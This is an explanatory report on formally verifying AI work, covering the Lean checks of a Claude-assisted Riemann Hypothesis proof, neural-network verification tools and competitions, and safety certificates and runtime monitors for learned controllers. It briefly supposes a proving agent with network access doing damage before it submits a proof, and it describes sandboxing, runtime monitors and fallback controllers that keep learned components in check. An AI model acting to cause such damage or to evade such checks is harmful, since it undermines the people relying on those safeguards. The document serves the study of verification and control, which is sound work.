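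Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the files. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's. The proof used only the three standard axioms.

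Answering Buzzard's last question took more work. Lean runs code contained in source files when it compiles them, so a hostile author could in principle write code that tampers with the compilation. The communities therefore also ran checkers on an export that holds the definitions and proof steps as plain data, so that none of the author's code runs.

The kernel itself could also be wrong. Lean has had bugs, and programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. But programmers who work from the same description of the logic may all make the same mistake, and running more of their kernels would not reveal it. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, partly address this problem. According to the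 joint statement quoted in Mint (2026), they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks. He rebuilt the library in isolation, and his build matched other people's byte for byte. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the whole export in just under 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted every file, although five needed a higher limit on the number of steps. Sutherland also confirmed five main theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the proof for about six weeks.

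menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that Sutherland's log still showed some complete replays in progress on the afternoon of 22 November. By then, every individual module had passed a replay in Lean's own kernel, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

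An error now seems very unlikely, and Sutherland puts the chance at about zero. Conventional refereeing has sometimes taken much longer and given less assurance. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales was not satisfied and led a project to produce a machine-checked proof, which was finished in 2014.

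Understanding the proof is separate from checking it. In December no journal had yet published a complete account for human readers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that an unnamed team has compressed the proof to some 76,000 lines. If so, more than 99 per cent of the original, all of which the kernels had checked, was unnecessary.

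The Riemann Hypothesis was unusually well suited to this procedure because it can be stated in one line and mathematicians agree about what it means. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, also passed the checks in Lean in September 2026. But Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians still disagree about whether the solution answers the original question. More logical checking cannot settle this kind of dispute.

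Many other questions need definitions that nobody had written in Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents have translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of checked code. This code will let researchers state far more theorems. But when agents write the definitions as well as the proofs, people lose the protection that Mathlib's older definition gave in Alpöge's case, unless they read the new definitions themselves.

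### Extracting a program from a network

Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed a way to verify skills that an AI learns from data rather than writing as a program. Researchers would train a network on the task, work out which algorithm it had learned, rewrite the algorithm as ordinary code and verify the code. They would then run the code and discard the network.

Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tried the extraction step in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and update an internal state, on 62 algorithmic tasks. Their system, MIPS, tried to write the internal state as whole numbers and tabulated how each new item changes it. It then searched for a short formula that reproduces the table and turned that formula into Python code. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit needs to store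 only whether there is a 1 to carry, so its state can be reduced to a single bit. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, writing programs directly, solved 30 and failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved.

That was a respectable result in 2024, but the tasks were tiny, and language models have since become far better at writing programs and proofs directly. In Tegmark's 2026 account of his group's work, agents prove theorems about code that programmers have already written, without any distillation. A network that recognises pedestrians would be much harder to distil than one that adds numbers. Its skill may depend on thousands of faint regularities in images, in which case no short program would reproduce it.

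### Outputs that have no theorem

The check covers only what the AI submits. An agent that looks for a proof on a computer with network access can do damage before it submits anything, even if the proof is flawless. Lwin confines the proving agent to a sandbox and lets it connect only to the model's provider. So people who check outputs still have to isolate the AI, and a verified operating-system kernel such as seL4 is useful for that.

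Most requests to an AI do not come with a theorem to prove. Suppose a patient sends a photograph of a mole and asks whether it is dangerous. Nobody has a formula that defines "dangerous" in terms of the photograph. The answer also depends on cells that the photograph may not show, and deduction cannot supply any missing information. An AI negotiating for a car could prove that it will never offer more than €10,000, but whether it got a good price depends on what the seller would have accepted.

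People can still ask for proofs about parts of such outputs, for example that a prescribed dose stays below a stated maximum or that a timetable has no clashes. These proofs are useful and easy to check. But a doctor who consults an AI usually worries less about the dose arithmetic than about whether the drug is the right one.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof assistant's kernel can do the verification. Mathematicians settled the validation for the Riemann Hypothesis long ago, but nobody has validated a specification of good medical advice.

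For any reply, a cryptographic proof can show that a specific language model generated it, but not that it is correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces such proofs. For a request of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a client can check the proof in about 17 seconds, but producing it has an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor compared with ordinary serving software. A hospital could use such a proof to confirm that the model answering its doctors is the one it tested, but the proof would still be valid if that model misread a scan.

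## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained neural network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, so one can try to prove theorems about it. Such a theorem covers the network's answers to all inputs of a stated kind, which removes the need to check each answer individually.

Many of the networks that researchers verify consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

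The specification defines a region of inputs and a safe set of outputs, and the verifier must determine whether every input in the region leads to an output in the safe set. For image classifiers, the usual specification is *local robustness*, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. For a photograph of a stop sign, for example, the region might contain every image in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 2 levels out of 256. Researchers began studying this property because of adversarial examples, which are small, deliberately chosen changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer.

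### Three bounds for a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units, and its output y is their sum:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same bounds hold for h₂, so y ≤ 4. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the specification. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same x₂, so it adds two maxima that cannot occur together.

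A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. The graph of ReLU(z) between z = −2 and z = 2 is flat up to zero and then rises to 2. It never goes above the straight line between its two ends, which is z/2 + 1. The line and the bent graph enclose a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. Applied to the two units, it gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

The x₂ terms cancel in the sum, so y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The remaining error comes from the space inside the triangle. At z = 0, for example, the line is at 1 but the unit's true output is 0.

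The third method splits each unit into its two cases, on (z is positive) and off. Within each combination of cases the network is an ordinary linear formula:

- If both units are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only h₁ is on, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only h₂ is on, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- If both are off, y = 0.

The exact maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the specification holds.

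In larger networks, tools carry linear bounds from layer to layer, a technique called *bound propagation*. Some tools instead use zonotopes, symmetric shapes that also capture how different quantities depend on the same inputs. A zonotope can accumulate many terms as it passes through a network. Limiting the number of terms makes the analysis faster but less precise, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

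### Branch and bound

Each unit can double the number of combinations of cases, so 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any tool to go through. *Branch and bound* uses the relaxation first and splits a unit into its cases only where the relaxation is too loose.

In the example, the relaxation gives y ≤ 3, which does not prove y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier splits h₁. If h₁ is off, then y = h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so the verifier does not need to split h₂ in that branch. If h₁ is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits h₂ as well and obtains y = 2x₁ in one case and y = x₁ + x₂ in the other. Both are at most 2. The proof takes three cases instead of four. For the weaker specification y ≤ 3.5, the first relaxation would have been enough without splitting.

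This saves much more work in large networks. If the sum inside a unit is positive throughout the region, or negative throughout, the unit is stable and needs no split. A small region leaves most units stable, so the amount of work a proof takes depends heavily on the region and on how much slack the specification allows. It also depends on how the network computes its answer. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer stable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

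If a network has only a few inputs, the verifier can instead cut the input region into smaller boxes and bound the output on each. Several tools do both.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that made this kind of verification practical for networks with a few hundred units. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, to ReLU units. The solver temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function, repairs the violation later, and splits the unit into cases only if the repairs keep failing.

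They also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but no one has found a fast general method for solving such a problem, and one would also quickly solve thousands of others. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". This becomes a question about a network when true is written as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit for each clause, and a few more to detect inputs other than 0 and 1, the network counts the false clauses. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether this count can be zero would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

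Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. A proof of such a property covers a whole range of flight situations, including the worst case, whereas a proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input.

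The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The same problems are now routine, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 instances. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved that the property held in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. One of these tools, PyRAT, took one to three seconds on each of the first 45 instances.

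### What current tools can verify

Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, award 10 points for each correct answer and deduct 150 for each incorrect one. In 2026 they ran 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, settled 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 46 per cent.

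These shares depend on the choice of instances, and almost a third of them come from one set of tiny sentence classifiers. The results for α,β-CROWN on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
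| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all its instances, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks also removed the instances that simple bound propagation could prove, so the figures in those rows are for harder cases.

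The traffic-sign networks show why people want such proofs. The best of them classified 96 per cent of German test images correctly. Yet no tool proved any of the 45 instances, which cover nine images and five sizes of change, and α,β-CROWN found a change that altered the network's answer in 36 of them.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for some of the best networks of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classifies 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers get well over 90 per cent right. For 66.0 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN can also prove that the network's answer stays correct under any change of up to 2 levels in each colour value. For changes of up to 8 levels, a similar network has an accuracy of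 57 per cent, and the proved share falls to 35 per cent. Even networks trained for the purpose can be slow to verify. On one of them, 14 per cent of the test images remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier's claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, because the tools in the competition do not have to supply a proof that a small kernel could check, as Lean's does. Users therefore have to trust the whole verifier, a large program with many optimisations. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

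In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The 1,135 incorrect answers include invalid and missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. One tool, Agate, accounts for 955 of them, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. The winner had one incorrect answer. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

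The organisers can count a proof as false only if someone produces a counterexample, so some false proofs may go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 instances, while the next best tool proved 123. The proposers had removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, so a program that always answered "holds" could have achieved the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its result needs confirmation. A newer benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses the problem of unnoticed false proofs by planting counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

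Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors add the terms of a sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

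*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. When the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of answers they counted as incorrect rose from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and cannot prove anything. For all the other tools together, the number rose from 7 to 58.

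Such a tolerance also changes the problem, because a "counterexample" can then be accepted even when the property is true. In 2026 the organisers therefore let only exact counterexamples overturn another tool's proof. These are checked on a fixed reference system, though that system also rounds numbers.

Rounding matters mainly when the proven bound is close to the specified limit. In the small network above, y is at most 2, so a rounding error of a millionth cannot break the specification y ≤ 2.5, but it could break y ≤ 2. A developer can require a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding at each step, as PyRAT does when it runs on a conventional processor.

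### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, and their attention heads are harder to bound than ReLU units. For each token, a head computes a query and multiplies it by a key from each token it can attend to. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of values taken from those tokens.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the worst case for even one attention head is NP-hard when the query can vary, even with only two tokens. The difficulty comes from multiplying the query by the key when both vary, not from softmax, which people often blame. The exact worst case can be computed efficiently if the query is fixed, or if the only changes are substitutions from a given list of tokens. The second case is closer to how text really varies.

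Bound propagation gives loose bounds on attention for much the same reason that intervals did on the small network. It bounds one operation at a time and adds up worst cases that cannot all occur for the same input. Ataei's method treats where a head attends and what it reads there as one problem. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of two standard bound-propagation methods. These bounds apply only to single heads, but the model's answer depends on all the heads and the layers between them.

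Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow small changes through several layers of GPT-2 small. They prove, for example, that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token. Their first-layer results are full proofs, but for deeper layers they estimate one error term from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, so those results are weaker than proofs. They found no counterexample in 450 trials. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, they certified 41 per cent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. An attack search found no violation in 91 per cent of cases, so many of the uncertified ones may well be stable.

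A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers. In many of their tests, Zhang and colleagues vary these numbers by at most 0.001 or 0.002, which they calculate is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. These tests therefore don't cover any sentence in which even one word has changed.

The properties checked for sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are closer to ones a user would recognise. One set of sentences contains different ways to ask a chatbot whether it is human, and another concerns medical questions. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a separate language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier had to prove that a small network puts every point of the box in the right class. This failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though some of the counterexamples may not correspond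 to any sentence. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

None of these theorems is about the text a language model writes. Proving that a model never reveals a password, for example, would require bounds that stay tight through dozens of layers and across every token the model generates, because each token becomes part of the next input.

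### Randomized smoothing and compact proofs

If a network is too large for bound propagation, *randomized smoothing* gives a different kind of guarantee. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A nearby input produces mostly the same noisy copies, so the most common answer cannot change abruptly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave an exact bound in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, the answer stays the same for all changes of length less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This limit is about σ for p = 0.84 and about 2.3σ for p = 0.99.

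The method needs no access to the weights and works for any architecture. But p is estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for every answer and tends to be less accurate when the noise is strong.

In a 2024 paper on compact proofs of model performance, Jason Gross and colleagues used *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, to shorten proofs of a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all its inputs. They tested this on small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers.

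Running a small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 on all of its roughly 17 million inputs proves its exact accuracy. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this. A shorter proof relies on an explanation of how the model works. For example, the small transformer's attention head might give more weight to larger numbers and then copy what it attends to. If the prover can show that the largest number always gets enough weight, a few calculations cover millions of inputs.

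The shorter proof usually gives a weaker bound because the explanation behind it never accounts for the weights completely, and the prover has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does the greatest possible harm. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds for proofs of similar length. They also found that the unexplained remainders add up from one part of the model to the next. In a model with many layers, the total could make the bound useless long before anyone has explained every part.

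Zhang and colleagues instead use proof to test explanations. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, numbered 0.1 and 0.10, as detecting a repeated name in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues examined both on 60 such sentences. With changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify that head 0.10 kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for head 0.1 in only one. The explanation was right for the original sentences, but much less stable for head 0.1 than for head 0.10.

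### Inputs outside the region

The most serious objection to local robustness is that each proof covers only the inputs inside its region. Suppose a verifier has proved that a classifier is robust around each of 10,000 test photographs, for changes of up to 2 levels. The next photograph the camera takes will almost certainly lie outside all those regions. If the car has moved a metre closer to the sign, most edges in the image have shifted and many colour values have changed by far more than 2 levels. The proofs do not apply to the new image, so we must again rely on testing to judge whether the network classifies it correctly.

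Robustness is also different from correctness. A network that answers "stop sign" to every image is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy counts a robust answer only if it is also correct, but someone must already know the correct answer for each test image.

*Global robustness* covers the whole input space by comparing every pair of nearby inputs. Recent work on verifying it includes *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). The property needs a careful definition because every useful classifier changes its answer somewhere, and two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. A specification can allow for this by exempting inputs that the network classifies with low confidence, but then it no longer protects those inputs.

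Another approach is to choose regions that correspond to real events. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the region represents small movements of a camera in a room. The tools produced 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 instances, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another benchmark, a second network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network. This combined network has only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 instances. However, the generator becomes part of the trusted base, so the theorem does not cover fog if the generator never produces a vehicle in fog.

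The objection largely doesn't apply to networks with a few physical inputs, because a region can include every value that the sensors can report. The ACAS Xu properties already cover large parts of the input space. VNN-COMP also has 12 instances in which a small network (at most about 4,000 parameters) has to satisfy safety conditions for every state of a simple machine within stated limits. Three tools settled all 12, proving that the conditions held in six and finding a state that violated them in each of the other six.

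## Proving that a controller keeps a physical system safe

A proof about a network's output covers a single decision. A controller makes many decisions per second, and each one changes the state the next one starts from, so a series of outputs that each look acceptable can still end in a crash. Control engineers therefore prove properties of the whole loop formed by the controller and the machine. They model the machine with equations of motion and check whether the loop can ever enter an unsafe state, even when a learned component proposes the actions.

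The *state* is the list of numbers that determines what can happen next. For the car in front of an obstacle, it is the distance d and the speed v, so the system has *dimension* two. The equations of motion have the form x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change and u is the controller's action. If the controller is a fixed function of the state, substituting it for u gives an equation x′ = f(x) for the system and controller together.

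### Reachable sets

The most direct method is to compute the *reachable set*, which contains every state the system can reach from its permitted starting states. The system is safe if no unsafe state is in this set. But *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) points out that the exact set is not computable for most hybrid systems, which combine software decisions with continuous motion. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one.

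Suppose the car starts to brake at 8 m/s² when it is 30 to 31 metres from the obstacle and moving at 19 to 20 m/s. One second later it is 14 to 16 metres away and moving at 11 to 12 m/s. A tool that stores these ranges as a box also includes the state of 14 metres and 11 m/s. The car can't reach that state, because only a car that started at 20 m/s gets that close, and it is still moving at 12 m/s. The extra states are harmless here, but in a longer calculation each step starts from the whole box, and the excess can grow until the set contains an unsafe state that the real system never enters.

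### Barrier certificates

An engineer can also leave open where the system goes and prove only that it never crosses a certain boundary. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that describes such a boundary. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) gives three conditions for it:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
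- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The gradient ∇B gives how fast B changes with each entry of the state, so ∇B · f is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to pass through B = 0 while B was rising. The third condition requires B to be falling there, so the system can never cross. B ≤ 0 is therefore an invariant, and proving this doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

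For the braking car, an obvious candidate is the stopping distance minus the actual distance, B = v²/(2b) − d. This is the earlier margin with its sign reversed. It just fails the third condition, because the margin stays constant during braking. If the engineer calculates the stopping distance for brakes of 7 m/s² while the real ones deliver 8, then B = v²/14 − d, and it changes at the rate

−8v/7 + v = −v/7

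This is negative as long as the car moves, and a car that has stopped stays where it is. However, the required distance at 20 m/s increases from 25 metres to 28.6.

According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), researchers introduced barrier certificates in the 2000s, apparently rediscovering an older theorem by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo. A certificate proves that a system is safe, but *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) stresses that failing to find a polynomial certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

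If the controller has not yet been chosen, the third condition changes. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) considers a system whose state changes in steps and requires that from every state with B ≤ 0, at least one available action leads to another state with B ≤ 0. A controller that always picks such an action is safe. Often several actions qualify, and a learned component can choose any of them.

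### Lyapunov functions

Barrier certificates show that something bad never happens. Engineers often also want *stability*, meaning that the system settles at a target state, such as a drone hovering on the spot. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov gave a method for proving this more than a century ago. If the target is x = 0, a *Lyapunov function* V must satisfy

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x, and
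- ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other state x.

V behaves like a height above the target that falls as long as the system is anywhere else. The conditions often hold only in part of the state space. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, consider the one-dimensional system x′ = −x + x³. With V = x², the rate of change is

2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²)

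which is negative when x lies between −1 and 1 but is not zero. From any such state the system returns to 0. From x = 1.5 it moves away at a rate of 1.875 and keeps accelerating. The states from which a system does return form its *region of attraction*.

A stable system may still be unsafe, since a drone can hit a wall on its way back to the hovering point. But if V falls everywhere on the edge of the region where V ≤ c, the system cannot leave that region. A Lyapunov function therefore also proves safety if such a region contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

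### Braking with a reaction time

The earlier braking example assumed that the car was already braking. A real controller reads its sensors, chooses an acceleration and chooses again up to T seconds later. In the worst case it chooses the maximum acceleration A and cannot correct this until the full T seconds have passed. During that time the car covers vT + AT²/2, and its speed rises to v + AT. It then needs (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop. The distance to the obstacle must be at least the sum of the two:

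d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

Multiplying out the square gives v²/(2b) + (A/b)(vT + AT²/2) for the last term. Collecting terms then gives

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

For v = 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the first term is 25 metres and the second is 1.25 × 2.01, or about 2.5. The car may accelerate only if it is at least 27.5 metres from the obstacle. With a slower controller, for which T = 0.5 s, the minimum distance is 37.8 metres.

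The invariant is still d ≥ v²/(2b). If the car accelerates, the test guarantees that the invariant will hold when the controller next acts. If the car brakes, the margin does not change. A simpler rule that allowed acceleration whenever d was above 25 metres would fail. From 25.1 metres, the car could accelerate for a tenth of a second and then be 23.1 metres from the obstacle but need 25.5 metres to stop.

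*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves this condition in the theorem prover KeYmaera for robots that drive along curves. The proof leaves v, b, A and T as symbols, so the theorem holds for all their permitted values.

The obstacle may also move in any direction at a speed of up to w. It can then keep approaching until the robot has stopped, which adds w × (T + (v + AT)/b) to the required distance. For the car above and a person walking towards it at 2 m/s, this adds 5.25 metres, for a total of about 32.8 metres. The theorem guarantees only that the robot is standing still if a collision happens. No controller can guarantee more, because the obstacle may run into a parked robot. A stricter version also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop, provided the obstacle reacts and brakes at least as well as the proof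 assumes.

A robot that never moves would satisfy all these conditions, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot can reach waypoints and cross intersections.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

The test for acceleration does not depend on how the controller picks an acceleration. A neural network can therefore drive the car while a small program, the *runtime monitor*, compares d with the required distance and brakes whenever d is too small. When the test passes, the network may output any acceleration up to A, or any braking up to b, because accelerating less or braking leaves more room. The theorem holds even if the network outputs full acceleration at every step, so nobody has to bound its output or analyse its weights. Mitsch and colleagues intend their results to be used this way with path planners they did not model.

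The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified fallback. A monitor switches to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a similar technique is called *shielding*. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment, and it blocks every action that would leave the system without a guaranteed way to avoid unsafe states. The shield can work during training as well as afterwards, so the system can learn without crashing.

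An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which can override the pilot much as Simplex overrides an unverified controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when a further delay would bring the path too close to the ground. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive. The system pulled it out, and the pilot survived. The rescue is evidence for the architecture more than for deductive proof, because the evidence for the system's reliability comes largely from simulation and flight tests.

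The monitor and the fallback are verified, but they also limit the system's performance. If the assumed braking power is very low or the assumed obstacles are very fast, the monitor will keep overriding a network that drives well.

### Learning a certificate

The braking certificate came from a formula for stopping distance. Robot arms and drones seldom have such a formula, and no general method finds one. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. They first train it on a sample of states, penalising it wherever it violates the certificate's conditions. A solver then searches the whole region for violations, and the researchers add any it finds to the training data and train the network again. This repeats until the solver proves that no violations are left. As with machine-written proofs, only the checker, in this case the solver, has to be trustworthy.

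*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to find Lyapunov functions made of ReLU units. Such a network divides the state space into many regions and is linear on each, which makes the conditions easier to check. Within each region, V takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking that V is positive at the corners is enough. The gradient of V is also constant within each region, so the only complicated part of ∇V · f is f, the machine's own motion. One example is a two-dimensional system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function valid for all states. A candidate with eight units divided the chosen domain into 16 regions and violated the conditions in ten of them. With more training and a larger network, the loop found a valid function in about eight seconds.

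The robot arm example shows why sampling is not enough. An early candidate violated the conditions in 545 regions, and every tool tested found a counterexample within three seconds. A later candidate violated them in only one region. Hyperlyve found that violation in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck had not found it after an hour.

Liu and colleagues at the University of Waterloo aimed to certify as much of the region of attraction as possible. They trained networks to solve an equation whose solution W is below 1 exactly inside that region. For x′ = −x + x³, one solution is W = x², which reaches 1 at the ends of the region, x = ±1. After training, they used the solver dReal to check how much of the region the networks could certify, without looping back to retrain them.

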